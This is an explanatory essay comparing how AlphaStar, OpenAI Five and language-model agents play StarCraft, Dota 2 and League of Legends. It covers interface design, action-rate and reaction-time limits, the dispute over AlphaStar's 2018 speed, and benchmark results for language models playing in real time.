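The scripts were mostly left over from the start of the project, when the network had only a few kinds of action. OpenAI gradually added more. Berner and colleagues believe the agent could have become stronger without the remaining scripts. They kept these scripts because the agent had already reached superhuman performance, and each new kind of action took engineering work and could make training unstable.

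### TextStarCraft II: counts in, orders out

Ma and colleagues removed much more of the game from the player's control. One of their sample reports, from about 15 minutes into a match, lists 47 workers, 3,005 minerals, 8 Void Rays (flying Protoss units) and 16 enemy Roaches (Zerg ground units). It doesn't include positions or health, so it would be the same whether the Roaches were on the far side of the map or inside the player's base, unhurt or nearly dead.

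The software first shortens each report with simple rules, then combines several of them into one prompt. The model writes an analysis and a list of decisions, such as to train a Stalker, build a shield battery and expand to a new base. The harness searches this text for commands it recognises and can match inexact wording. It queues the commands, and the game takes them one at a time. The model can only choose from a closed list of commands. Li and colleagues, who used the same environment, print this list with numbers from 0 to 71.

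The queue lets one reply supply several steps of play. Models in Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* also send their commands in batches. A model that took ten seconds to reply would miss 240 game updates between replies and, with one command per reply, could give only six commands a minute. With a batch, it can order a supply depot, three workers and an attack in one reply.

However, the model chooses every command in a batch using the same information. By the time the harness carries out the last one, the enemy army may have moved or the money may be gone. Batches therefore suit macro much better than micro.

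### LLM-PySC2: the full set of commands in text

Li, Ni and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLM-PySC2* that TextStarCraft II and a similar environment removed most of the control over units and made StarCraft too simple. They built their alternative on PySC2, DeepMind's software for connecting programs to StarCraft II. PySC2 has about 500 functions for the three races, which they turned into text commands, including over 100 for Protoss. A model writes the name of an action, followed by details such as screen coordinates or a unit's identification tag, and the software translates this into PySC2 functions.

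The model also receives much more information. The text lists each on-screen unit's position, health and status, reference notes on nearby units, the available commands and any errors from the last step. The software can add images of the screen and the overview map, with lines and labels that help the model read coordinates. Li and colleagues included images because terrain and relative positions are hard to understand from text alone.

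This is a lot for one model to handle, so the environment divides the game among several. A Commander sends instructions to models that control groups of soldiers, and a Developer runs the economy and asks a Builder to place buildings. The models coordinate through written messages. Researchers can switch on two easier modes. In one, the Commander directs all the units itself, and in the other, the Developer orders buildings without choosing where they go. With both on, the environment works much like TextStarCraft II.

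With both easier modes on, GPT-4o-mini won 92% of its games against level three of the built-in AI. It won none when it had to control groups of soldiers in detail. It also won none when it had to choose where to place buildings, because the Builder often chose dangerous or invalid positions.

Each setting had only twelve games, but a fall from 92% to 0% is far too large to put down to chance. The harder modes also added more models, which had to coordinate through messages, so some of the losses may have come from that rather than from the precision of the commands. Li and colleagues note that the full set of commands allows better play in theory but makes it harder for a model to produce correct commands.

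The table compares the four interfaces. For LLM-PySC2, it describes the mode with full control.

| System | Information | Precision of commands | Work done by scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar on Battle.net | Overview map and list of units with attributes, with less detail on enemies outside the camera view | Any group of its own units, and a target unit or a point on a 256 × 256 grid | None of the decisions |
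| OpenAI Five | About 16,000 numbers covering everything the team can see | One hero per network, with a target unit or a point on a 9 × 9 grid | Ability upgrades, purchases, item slots and the courier |
| TextStarCraft II | Counts of resources, units and buildings, without positions or health | A command from a fixed list | Placing buildings, choosing targets and steering units |
| LLM-PySC2 | Text with positions and health, reference notes and optional images | Groups of units, with coordinates or a target unit | Moving the camera, selecting units and translating commands |

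### One order through two interfaces

Suppose a Terran player has 30 marines, the basic Terran soldiers, and wants to attack with 12 while the rest guard the base. This example is only an illustration for TextStarCraft II, because Ma and colleagues had their models play Protoss.

To attack with 12 of its 30 marines, AlphaStar would choose "attack" as the type of action, then pick the marines from its list. There are about 86 million ways to pick them, and some are much better than others. For example, marines that start close together will arrive together, and badly wounded ones may be better left behind.

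AlphaStar must then choose a target. If the target is a point on the map, there are 65,536 options, which brings the number of possible versions of this one order to about 5.7 trillion. If the target is a particular enemy unit, that unit has to be inside the camera view, so AlphaStar may need to move the camera first. Finally, it chooses a delay. A long delay might be fine while the marines are walking, but it would be dangerous once they are fighting. If the marines need to kite, AlphaStar also has to give each of the orders involved.

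In TextStarCraft II, the model would read that it has 30 marines and perhaps that it has seen 16 Roaches. If it decided that this was a good time to attack, it would order an attack on the enemy base. The order cannot specify how many marines to send, so the model could not send 12 and keep 18 at home. Scripts would choose the targets and move the marines during the fight.

In TextStarCraft II, the model therefore has one main decision to make and can hardly give the order badly. AlphaStar can give the same order in trillions of ways, many of them poor but some much better than the script's. If the marines win, the credit for the fighting goes to AlphaStar, whereas in TextStarCraft II much of it goes to whoever wrote the script.

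### Structured data and the work of seeing

A common objection to AlphaStar and OpenAI Five is that they skipped a large part of the game, which is working out what is happening on the screen. Human players see a crowded, moving picture in which units overlap and health appears as small bars. The agents received this information already sorted and exact. When DeepMind (2019) described AlphaStar as "trained directly from raw game data", "raw" referred to the game's records of its units, not the picture on the screen.

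OpenAI deliberately left out the screen image. Berner and colleagues wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computing they needed many times over. These are good reasons, but the results still don't show that either agent could have played from the screen.

The objection matters most when comparing the agents with humans. It can't explain why language models do worse than the agents, because language models don't have to interpret images in TextStarCraft II either. One could even argue that language models have the easier job, since they receive a short summary and never have to control individual units.

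But the summary also omits information a strong player needs. A model cannot determine whether its army stands between the enemy and its base without unit positions, or which wounded units to pull back without their health, even if the interface had a command for it. Neither can be inferred from a list of counts. Ma and colleagues list the lack of visual information and the scripted micro as limitations.

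I think the reply is right about TextStarCraft II, but the LLM-PySC2 results complicate it.

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, received positions, health and pictures, but it still lost every game at level three once it had to use them for detailed control. Missing information therefore can't be the whole problem, at least for this model. A model also has to turn the information into precise commands, and AlphaStar had a large advantage here. It had used its own interface for billions of steps of training, while GPT-4o-mini had to learn a new one from its instructions.

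More detail also takes longer to process. In experiments with TextStarCraft II, Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 took about 12.4 seconds per call with Ma and colleagues' prompt and 13.8 seconds with their own, which added expert tactics and priorities and used 36% more tokens. Adding the position and health of every unit would make the prompts even longer, and a real-time match continues while the model processes them.

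## Action rate and reaction time: the limits put on specialised agents

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five could act so fast that their developers had to slow them down. Otherwise, matches against humans would have tested little besides speed. Language models take seconds to make each decision, which puts them at a disadvantage in real-time games.

### How speed can replace judgement

In a StarCraft fight, good control can make up for a worse army. In an invented example, suppose a soldier with 50 health fires once a second for 10 damage, and a beast with 100 health chases it and bites once a second for 25. If the soldier stands still, it fires two shots before the beast arrives and one or two more before the second bite kills it, leaving the beast with at least 60 health. If the soldier kites, retreating between shots, and is fast enough to keep its distance, it kills the beast with ten shots and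 takes no damage.

Kiting takes two commands per shot, one to fire and one to retreat, or 120 a minute at one shot a second. A person can manage that for one soldier. Eight soldiers running from eight beasts in different directions would need 960 well-timed commands a minute, which is too many for any person. A program that can issue that many wins a fight that a sensible human would avoid, even if its plan for the match is no better than its opponent's.

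But speed alone doesn't make a strong player. Korzekwa notes in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, that simple StarCraft II bots have for years controlled dozens of units individually in ways no human can. These bots still could not beat highly skilled people. Some bots gave tens of thousands of commands a minute, yet Vinyals and colleagues write that before AlphaStar no StarCraft bot had defeated a professional or even a strong casual player.

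### What an APM figure leaves out

StarCraft players usually measure speed in actions per minute, or APM. Average APM covers the whole match, while peak APM covers a short window, often five seconds, scaled up to a minute. Many actions do nothing, such as repeated presses of the same key or clicks on a spot where the player has already sent units, so a count of effective actions excludes them.

Action counts such as APM don't measure precision or reaction time. Precision is how reliably a command reaches its intended target, and a misclick adds as much to APM as an accurate click. Reaction time is the delay between an event and the player's first command in response. A player can sustain 300 APM and still take a full second to respond to an ambush.

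Suppose two players each take 180 actions in a minute that includes a five-second fight. Player A acts at a steady pace, and two-thirds of A's actions during the fight are repeats. Player B saves actions for the fight and wastes none of them.

| | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the whole minute | 180 | 180 |
| Actions in the five-second fight | 15 | 50 |
| APM during the fight | 180 | 600 |
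| Effective actions in the fight | 5 | 50 |

The players have the same average, but B has ten times as much control over the fight. Comparing their peaks would understate the gap, showing only a little over a threefold difference.

### Ten wins and an argument

AlphaStar won five private games against TLO on December 12, 2018, and five against MaNa a week later. DeepMind announced the results in a live broadcast on January 24, 2019, and released recordings of the games. Each professional faced a different agent in every game, so neither could learn one opponent's habits.

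DeepMind said in its announcement that AlphaStar had averaged about 280 APM, well below the professionals, and had taken 350 milliseconds on average to act on what it observed. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Many StarCraft players disagreed. Their argument ran roughly like this:

1. Fights largely decide a match, and control of the units can decide a fight.
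2. In the important fights, AlphaStar gave commands in bursts that no human could match.
3. AlphaStar never misclicked, because it sent commands straight to the game without a mouse.
4. Repeated keys inflate human APM, so similar totals hide very different amounts of control.
5. AlphaStar therefore won mainly through speed and accuracy, and its wins say little about its judgement.

The claim about repeated keys is the easiest to check because a StarCraft II replay lists every command. Korzekwa's figures for the second game against MaNa make AlphaStar look like the slower player. It averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) to MaNa's 270, and its highest five-second rate was 495 APM to MaNa's 615.

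MaNa reached 615 actions per minute early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building, mostly without giving either a new order. AlphaStar's action rate peaked during the fight that probably won it the game. It moved its units into MaNa's base in a tight group, concentrated fire on the most vulnerable enemies, and disabled others with a special ability that lifted them off the ground. It also gave a few orders at its own base to keep production going.

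Even useful human actions can take little effort. Serral, then a top player, once gave about 100 commands in ten seconds, but about a third of them came from holding down a key to turn larvae into soldiers. With modified computer settings, a held key can repeat over 100 times a second, or 6,000 APM. Korzekwa also added pointless actions to a game against the built-in AI, which raised his average from 50 APM to 130, but he played about as well as before.

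To find out how fast humans can act in combat, Korzekwa examined 15 recorded games between professionals, mostly chosen to include unusually fast players. The players often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute (APM) over five seconds outside combat, but usually peaked at 200 to 350 during it. A few combat peaks were higher, but those all seemed to include repeated clicks or commands for managing the economy. Korzekwa found no clear case of a human exceeding 400 to 450 APM on combat alone.

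In its slowest win against MaNa, AlphaStar still peaked at almost 500 actions per minute (APM) in combat. Across the games, it averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of combat 14 times, and over 500 APM for more than five seconds six times. It did this without repeated clicks or misclicks. Korzekwa concluded that the speed advantage was large enough to substantially influence the match, and that AlphaStar probably won because of it.

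### Why the comparison stayed difficult

Korzekwa found the dispute harder to settle than he had expected. In a busy fight, a player may target an enemy, train three soldiers at home and click twice on the same spot, all within a second. Korzekwa, who was not an expert player, had to decide which of these actions counted as combat, and he did so by eye. His software also sometimes got the timing of events wrong by a few seconds, which matters for a five-second window.

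These problems make the 400 to 450 ceiling uncertain. But Korzekwa had looked for fast players, which should have made high human peaks easier to find, so the evidence that AlphaStar had superhuman bursts is fairly strong.

It is much harder to show that AlphaStar's bursts of fast actions decided the result. That would require the same agents to play the same opponents at a lower speed, and DeepMind did not report such a test. AlphaStar also had an unrestricted view of the map, which helped it coordinate attacks from several directions. Either advantage might have been enough to decide a close game.

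AlphaStar also showed some evidence of poor judgement. MaNa won the live game in January 2019 by harassing it in a way it could not handle sensibly. That agent had a camera restriction and only about half as much training as the agents that had beaten him in December, so its weakness may not have been typical. But a strong human would normally have worked out a response to the attack during the game.

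Some StarCraft players wanted to see an AI win while acting clearly slower than a human. Korzekwa's analysis suggests a reasonable standard for this. One professional won a game while peaking at only 215 actions per minute (APM) in combat, so a player can succeed at professional level without acting much faster than that.

### The limits on Battle.net

For the 2019 test on Battle.net, DeepMind set new limits in consultation with professional players and Blizzard employees. Software between AlphaStar and the game allowed at most 22 non-duplicate actions in each five-second window, equivalent to 264 a minute. AlphaStar could still save actions for a fight, but only within the same window.

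Vinyals and colleagues warn that these actions are hard to convert into the actions per minute (APM) that StarCraft II displays, because one of AlphaStar's four-part actions can replace several human key presses and clicks. They also published the game's own count of effective actions per minute for AlphaStar and for human players on Battle.net. The 99.9% columns give the rate that a player stayed below 99.9% of the time.

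| Race | AlphaStar, average | Humans, average | AlphaStar, 99.9% | Humans, 99.9% | AlphaStar, maximum | Humans, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 | 571 | 873 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 | 587 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 | 823 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar's average action rates were slightly higher than the humans', but its peaks were much lower. Those peaks still exceeded its limit of 22 actions per five-second window, or 264 per minute, probably because the game counts actions differently from the limit and because AlphaStar could use most of its 22 actions early in a window.

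The human maximums can make people look faster in combat than they are, even when only effective actions are counted. A rate of 4,166 actions a minute is about 69 a second, too many for anyone to decide on separately. A Zerg player could reach it by holding down a key to produce soldiers, as Serral's example suggests.

Korzekwa's check of the recordings is less systematic but more useful here. In games that players believed were against AlphaStar, the highest five-second rates he saw were about 380 APM, outside combat. That is below his estimate of the human ceiling.

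Human opponents also seem to have identified AlphaStar by its odd habits rather than its speed. Lowko, a Dutch player and commentator, became suspicious when an opponent who had clearly lost began lifting buildings off the ground and dropping workers into his base to fight. The recording showed that the opponent had never used control groups, which almost all strong players use.

TLO approved the new conditions. In a statement published with the paper, he said that AlphaStar had excellent and precise control but "doesn't feel superhuman". He took part in the project, so his approval was not independent, but he had lost five games to the earlier version and could compare the two.

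### AlphaStar's delays

On Battle.net, network delay and computation put about 110 milliseconds between AlphaStar observing the game and its action taking effect. AlphaStar also chose a wait as part of each action, which averaged 370 milliseconds and sometimes lasted several seconds.

If AlphaStar always waited exactly 370 milliseconds between observations, its average reaction time would be about 295 milliseconds. That is halfway between about 110 milliseconds, for an enemy that appears just before an observation, and 370 + 110 = 480 milliseconds, for one that appears just after. The real average would be longer, because the waits vary and an enemy is more likely to appear during a long one.

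This is close to human speed, since people typically take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see. AlphaStar had to choose the length of each wait in advance. It could choose short waits when a fight seemed likely, but an unexpected attack could catch it in the middle of a long one, much as it might catch a human who was looking elsewhere.

### More speed made AlphaStar worse

DeepMind also tested how the action limit affected AlphaStar's strength by training agents with different limits, in the same small Protoss set-up as its tests of human data. The last column below uses the Elo formula to estimate how often each agent would beat the one with the standard limit.

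| Limit, compared with the standard | Actions per minute | Elo | Estimated win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 1,145 | 9% |
| 25% | 66 | 1,419 | 33% |
| 50% | 132 | 1,536 | 49% |
| 100% | 264 | 1,540 | 50% |
| 200% | 528 | 1,411 | 32% |
| No limit | – | 1,392 | 30% |

Halving AlphaStar's action limit made almost no difference to its performance, and at a quarter of the limit it would still win a third of its games. Its strength under the standard limit therefore didn't depend on using every action it was allowed. Performance dropped much more at 10% of the limit, because an agent with about two actions every five seconds can barely run its economy while fighting.

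Vinyals and colleagues were surprised to find that allowing more actions made the agent weaker. They suggest that agents with more actions spent their training refining their control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies. This fits the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep an agent in strategies it already knows, since better control immediately wins more games.

The experiment is good evidence that speed was not the main source of the later AlphaStar's skill, but it doesn't overturn the criticism of the December 2018 matches. The agents in the experiment trained for 10 billion steps, about a twentieth as long as those in the full league, and a longer run might have given the faster agents time to learn both micro and strategy. They also played against other programs, and a human might have had far more trouble with an agent with no limit.

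### OpenAI Five's reaction time

Controlling one hero takes fewer commands than running a StarCraft army, so Berner and colleagues treat reaction time, rather than APM, as the main measure of dexterity in Dota 2. The game runs at 30 frames per second and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so each hero could act at most once every 133 milliseconds, or 450 times a minute.

OpenAI Five originally reacted in about 80 milliseconds. In summer 2018, before its matches against professionals at The International, OpenAI raised the reaction time to 200 milliseconds to bring it closer to human speed. OpenAI said it had seen no sign that the change affected how the agent played, and attributed its strength more to teamwork than to reflexes.

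Berner and colleagues give the final OpenAI Five agent's average reaction time as 217 milliseconds, or 6.5 frames. This seems a small advantage over the typical human figure of 250 milliseconds, but they note that reliable data on professional Dota 2 players is hard to find.

The comparison with human reaction tests may also understate the difference. A person in a reaction test knows what to expect and where to look. In a match, a player may be checking another part of the map when an enemy appears, and then has to recognise the danger and choose a response. OpenAI Five's 217 milliseconds included choosing an action and did not change with the state of the game, even in a crowded fight.

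### Five heroes with the same information

All five copies of OpenAI Five's network received the team's full view of the game at every step, while human players have to look at the right part of the map or hear about it from a teammate. Slowing OpenAI Five's reactions did not remove this advantage.

Suppose an enemy hero with little health walks into view of one player at the edge of the map. On a human team, that player might call out the enemy's position, and the others would have to listen, look and decide whether to help, which could easily take a few seconds. All five of OpenAI Five's networks would have the enemy's exact position and health at the next step, and their heroes could all respond within about a quarter of a second.

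The networks did not send each other messages, but they had trained together for months, so each could act on what the others were likely to do. A human team builds a similar understanding through practice, but its members never have the same information at the same moment.

The networks' shared information complicates OpenAI's explanation that the agent won through teamwork. Berner and colleagues report that it relied heavily on large group battles, where shared information would help most. Some of its teamwork was probably good judgement about when to fight. The rest may have come from an interface that no human team could have, and the matches don't show how much each contributed. A fairer test might give each network only what is on its own hero's screen and make the networks communicate at the speed of speech.

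AlphaStar controlled its whole army from one network, as a single human does, so it didn't have this advantage. It still kept its precision, because the 2019 limits restricted how often it could act but didn't introduce misclicks.

### Elon Musk's challenge

On November 25, 2025, Elon Musk proposed a match with stricter conditions. He suggested that Grok 5, the next language model from his company xAI, should try to beat the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. League of Legends is a five-against-five game similar to Dota 2. According to Musk's post, which *TLoL* (2025) reproduces, Grok could look at the monitor only through a camera, with no better than normal human eyesight, and could react and click no faster than a human.

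Each condition removes a kind of advantage that has complicated earlier matches or could complicate this one.

| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| A camera pointed at the monitor | Lists of units, exact health values and other data taken directly from the game |
| Normal (20/20) eyesight | A high-resolution camera that picks up details too small for a person to see |
| Human reaction time | Dodging or interrupting an attack faster than a person could, as OpenAI Five might have done at 80 milliseconds |
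| Human click rate | Bursts of commands like AlphaStar's in December 2018 |

Musk also said that Grok 5's design would let it play "any game just by reading the instructions and experimenting", VnExpress reports in *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*. If Grok 5 learned League of Legends this way, the match would test a general-purpose model rather than another specialised agent. But "experimenting" could mean a few practice games or millions. After millions of games of self-play, Grok's weights would be specialised to League of Legends much as OpenAI Five's were to Dota 2.

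The click rule would also need more detail, because a limit on the average would still allow superhuman bursts, and professionals are much faster than ordinary players. 飯田 (2026), in *Fakerの「7秒で20回カメラ切り替え」動画が話題に*, describes a video of Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, the game's most famous player, switching his view 20 times in seven seconds. At that pace, the camera switches alone would come to about 171 a minute.

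The two published rules also don't cover precision or how five Grok players could communicate. Five copies could each watch their own monitor and send one another exact descriptions of what they saw, much faster than people can talk. Requiring a camera would remove the direct feed from the game but preserve part of OpenAI Five's advantage.

T1, Faker's team and the reigning world champions, publicly accepted Elon Musk's offer of a match. Sheep Esports reported that Marc Merrill, a co-founder of Riot Games, replied "Let's Discuss", and that most commentators considered T1 heavy favourites. *LoL World Champs T1 Take Up Elon Musk Offer of Match* reports that the former professional Joedat "Voyboy" Esfahani said beating a top team by 2026 was "definitely not possible". Faker said in December 2025 that he believed T1 would win.

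There is no public report that the match has taken place. It had no date in April 2026, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*. In July, Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes as a model for coding and other work tasks. Grok 5 had not been released by December 7, 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Musk had said on November 10 that Grok 5 might need another two or three months. That would put its release in January or February 2027, after the year he had set for the match.

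## Language models as real-time players of StarCraft and Dota 2

Brood War runs at 24 frames a second, so about 720 frames pass while a language model reasons for 30 seconds. In that time an opponent can train two workers from one building, or start an attack that the model has no information about. AlphaStar, which waited 370 milliseconds on average between observations, would have acted about 80 times in the same period.

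### Where the time goes

Before a model can write anything, it has to process its input, which includes the instructions, the current state of the game and whatever the harness has kept from earlier in the match. It then writes its reply one token at a time. For long replies, the writing takes up nearly all of the delay, which Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, approximate as

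T = N × t

where N is the number of tokens and t is the time per token. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, so that t is 0.02 seconds. A reply of 1,500 tokens, most of them reasoning, takes 30 seconds. A bare command of 20 tokens takes 0.4 seconds, and for a reply that short, the time spent processing the input matters too.

Tool calls add to this delay. A model that lists its units, then checks what the enemy has, then gives an order is delayed three times.

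A harness can partly compensate for a model's slowness. It can accept commands in batches, and it can call the model less often, as Ma and colleagues' software does by combining several observations into one prompt. Some harnesses let a model start subagents, copies of itself that work simultaneously on separate jobs such as the economy and the army. Each copy is still no faster, and the copies have to keep one another informed. Users can also set many models to reason less, which saves time but may lead to worse decisions.

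Language-model agents for StarCraft II typically avoid the problem by pausing the game at each decision until the model responds, according to *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A score from a paused game is evidence about the quality of a model's decisions, but not about whether it could make them in time.

### StarCraft II, mostly with the game paused

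In 2023 and 2024, Ma and colleagues tested ten language models in TextStarCraft II. The models played Protoss against the game's built-in AI, which played Zerg at level five. The game probably paused while the models responded, since that is the usual practice.

| Model | Wins in 20 games |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11 |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned | 9 |
| Qwen 1.8B, fine-tuned | 8 |
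| Gemini Pro | 5 |
| GLM-4 | 4 |
| Claude 2.1 | 3 |
| ChatGLM3 6B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 1 |

The tenth model, Llama 2 70B, could not produce usable commands. The other nine each won at least once at level five, but only two won more than half of their games. Ma and colleagues' summary that most of the models defeated level five is therefore true only if a single win counts. Results also worsened quickly as the opponent got harder. With the longer of its two prompts, GPT-3.5 won 84% of its games at level four but only 8% at level six.

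Spending less time at the supply limit, one measure of good macro, did not lead to more wins. Claude 2.1 spent 2.2% of its time there, the lowest share of any model, and won three games. GPT-3.5 had the highest share, 7.8%, and won eleven.

Ma and colleagues also ran real-time matches against people, using the fine-tuned Qwen 1.8B on home computers. This model had learned to turn a summary of the game into a list of commands without writing out an analysis, so its replies were short. It won all ten games against a new player, split its games evenly with the Gold player (rated 2,556 MMR), and lost ten games to the Grandmaster (5,001) and all ten to a professional (5,918).

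They concluded that the model played on par with Gold-level players, but the evidence is thin. The model won five of ten games against one person, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

Leaving out the written analysis seems to have reduced performance only slightly. The two fine-tuned Qwen models won eight and nine games against level five, while GPT-3.5, whose games they were trained on, won eleven. The choice of training games mattered more. Fine-tuning on all of GPT-3.5's games led to 28 wins in 100, compared with 54 when the training set included only the wins with the best use of supply.

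Ma and colleagues argue that their language model showed better judgement than AlphaStar in some ways. In one example, AlphaStar builds no defences against Oracles, fast Protoss flyers that can kill many workers. In another, the language model detects a Roach Warren, the building a Zerg player needs to make Roaches, and orders defences before any attack arrives. These moments were selected from different games against very different opponents. They are evidence that a language model can apply general knowledge of StarCraft during a match, but not that its decisions were better overall.

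### StarWM: a forecast before each decision

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve a language model's decisions by adding a world model called StarWM, a second network that predicts what will happen in the game. They built it by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 50,000 examples from games between a scripted player and the built-in AI. Each example paired a position and a set of commands with the position five seconds later.

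During a match, the language model proposes commands, StarWM predicts the position five seconds ahead, and the language model then confirms or changes its proposal. In one case, the language model proposed building a supply depot. StarWM predicted that this would leave only 50 minerals, while the player still had room for 18 more supply, so the language model trained a worker instead.

They tested this on a single map, with Terran on both sides and 20 games per setting.

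| Player | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B with StarWM | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B with StarWM | 50% | 40% | 50% |

Twenty games are too few to trust any single comparison, but over all three levels the larger model won 13 of 60 games alone and 28 of 60 with StarWM, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. These scores are hard to compare with Ma and colleagues' results because the races and maps differed, and the two papers use different names for the levels (level five is "Harder" in one and "Hard" in the other).

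Much of the improvement in macro came from letting the model check its work. At level seven, Qwen3-8B alone spent 59% of its time blocked by the supply limit, and only a quarter of its commands were valid. When it reviewed its own proposal without a forecast, the blocked time fell to 9% and the share of valid commands rose to 78%. But it won only one game in 20, compared with four when it also had StarWM's forecasts.

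All of this took time. The next table gives Qwen3-8B's results at level seven. In the table, "summaries" refers to a version of Ma and colleagues' method.

| Method | Wins in 20 games | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 0 | 2.0 seconds |
| Summaries | 2 | 6.3 seconds |
| StarWM | 4 | 11.6 seconds |
| Summaries and StarWM | 7 | 14.9 seconds |

The slowest method, which used StarWM's forecasts, performed best with the game paused but might well have been useless in a running game. StarWM forecasts the position five seconds ahead, but the model takes 11.6 seconds to decide, so the forecast moment would have passed before the command arrived. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real-time play would require forecasts that need less computation, and suggest predicting only what changes or training a smaller world model.

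The tests of the forecasts are also relevant to slow players, who could partly make up for acting on old information by working out what has probably changed. Without fine-tuning, both Qwen models' predictions five seconds ahead were mostly no better than a copy of the current position. StarWM was much better at predicting its own side's economy, buildings and army, but it was no better than the copy at predicting where the enemy's forces would be.

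### Brood War Bench: models against models at full speed

Swerdlow tested much newer models in Brood War without pausing the game for them. The project began with a version of the game that people could play only by instructing AI agents. Some friends who had barely played StarCraft did surprisingly well by just asking their agent to attack, which led it to build a small army and do so. Swerdlow then tried the agents without people.

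The field had nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, several of them at more than one setting for how much they reason. That made 19 configurations. Each played every other once, for a total of 19 × 18 / 2 = 171 games. The top ten were:

| Model and reasoning setting | Wins in 18 games | APM | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, extra high | 18 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| Astra, medium | 16 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
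| Claude Fable | 15 | 12.6 | $12.24 |
| Astra, low | 14 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| 5.6 Sol, medium | 13 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| 5.6 Sol, low | 12 | 18.1 | $9.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 | 10.5 | $20.78 |
| 5.6 Sol, extra high | 11 | 8.0 | $3.23 |
| 5.6 Luna, low | 9 | 23.8 | $0.42 |
| 5.6 Terra, extra high | 9 | 15.8 | $2.10 |

Astra, Sol, Luna and Terra are OpenAI models that played through the company's coding agent, Codex. The winner took 12.6 actions per minute, or about one every five seconds. Even the fastest configuration took only about a tenth of the 264 actions per minute that DeepMind allowed AlphaStar.

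Games cost more when the models reasoned less. Astra cost twice as much per game at its low reasoning setting as at its highest, and Sol cost almost three times as much. This is probably because a model that reasons less plays faster, so it is called more often, and each call has to process the state of the game again.

Swerdlow judged that none of the models played beyond beginner level. Even the best two, Astra and Fable, failed to build complex armies or defend against simple attacks. No human or built-in AI took part in the tournament, so the beginner rating is one observer's judgement, though the recorded mistakes support it.

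The OpenAI models' best recurring tactic was to send a worker across the map to attack the enemy's workers or buildings. A single worker does little damage, and a human player would deal with it in a few seconds. The tactic worked "shockingly well" against other models because they often spent dozens of seconds reasoning about the worker and did nothing else.

The same models were poor at steady production. They delayed research, sent one or two basic units at a time into defended bases, and used their workers in final battles they could not win. Subagents made some of these problems worse. Codex often created separate subagents for the economy, army production and army control, which hardly communicated. The army-control subagent would attack with each new soldier as it appeared, because it had not received the others' plan to build a larger force.

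Fable more often built up an economy and researched better units. In one game it won with Mutalisks, flying Zerg units that take several steps to unlock. In another, Fable had built the structures for advanced Terran units when Opus 5 overran its base.

xAI's Grok 4.6 did worst of the models Swerdlow describes. In one game, at its extra high setting, it gave six batches of commands in 43 minutes, about one every seven minutes, and never produced a combat unit. Slow reasoning alone doesn't explain this. The log of that game has 11,138 reasoning tokens, which a model writing 50 tokens a second would finish in under four minutes. Unless the log is incomplete, Grok spent most of the match neither reasoning nor acting. Swerdlow describes such games as failures to keep observing and acting rather than bad strategies.

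Brood War Bench appears to be the most recent published test of language models playing StarCraft directly in real time. McPheeters' October 2026 update tests bots that the models wrote beforehand, which avoids the delay.

### How much of this was speed

Slowness is the obvious explanation for these results. Swerdlow found that older models treated the match as a turn-based game and opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. Newer models were more aware that thinking takes time but sometimes made the same mistake. Swerdlow suggests this may be why some settings with less reasoning did better.

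The faster models did not win more games, which suggests that speed was not the main thing separating them. Astra's slowest setting won all 18 of its games, while its fastest, which gave about twice as many commands, won 14. Luna was nearly as fast as Astra's fastest setting but won only half of its games. Across the top ten, the correlation between actions per minute and wins is about −0.14, which is close to zero.

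It would be wrong to conclude that slower play was better. Astra's two settings lost four games between them, all at the fast setting. If the two were equally strong, the chance of all four losses falling on the fast setting would be about

C(18, 4) / C(36, 4) = 3,060 / 58,905 ≈ 5%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k games out of n. The chance of all four falling on either one of the two settings is twice that, so a gap this large would come up about one time in ten by luck. Sol shows no clear pattern either, with 11, 13 and 12 wins from its slowest setting to its fastest.

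These comparisons also cover only a narrow range, from 8 to 26 actions per minute, and the models played only each other. A player making 13 actions per minute may be at no disadvantage against one making 26 if neither can control a fight, but both might still lose to a person making 100. The tournament therefore can't show how much stronger Astra would be if it could think instantly.

Astra's economy is better evidence that speed was not the only problem. A Terran or Protoss worker takes about 12.5 seconds to train, so one main building can add about 24 workers in five minutes to the four that a player starts with, with only about five commands a minute. At the five-minute mark, Astra averaged 14.7 living workers and had 241 minerals unspent, enough for four more. Some of its workers had probably died, and it played Zerg in some games, where production works differently. Even so, it had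 time to manage its economy and production better.

Sending soldiers into a defended base one by one is also a planning mistake, and giving the same orders faster would not fix it. Swerdlow reports that Codex became much better at timing its attacks and coordinating its subagents when he helped direct it. The models were no faster in those games, but a person supplied some of the judgement.

The paused games in StarCraft II suggest the same thing. Qwen3-32B had unlimited time for every decision and still lost at least three-quarters of its games to the built-in AI. It is a much weaker model than Astra, so this result doesn't show how well Astra would play with the game paused. Rerunning Swerdlow's tournament with pauses would test this directly.

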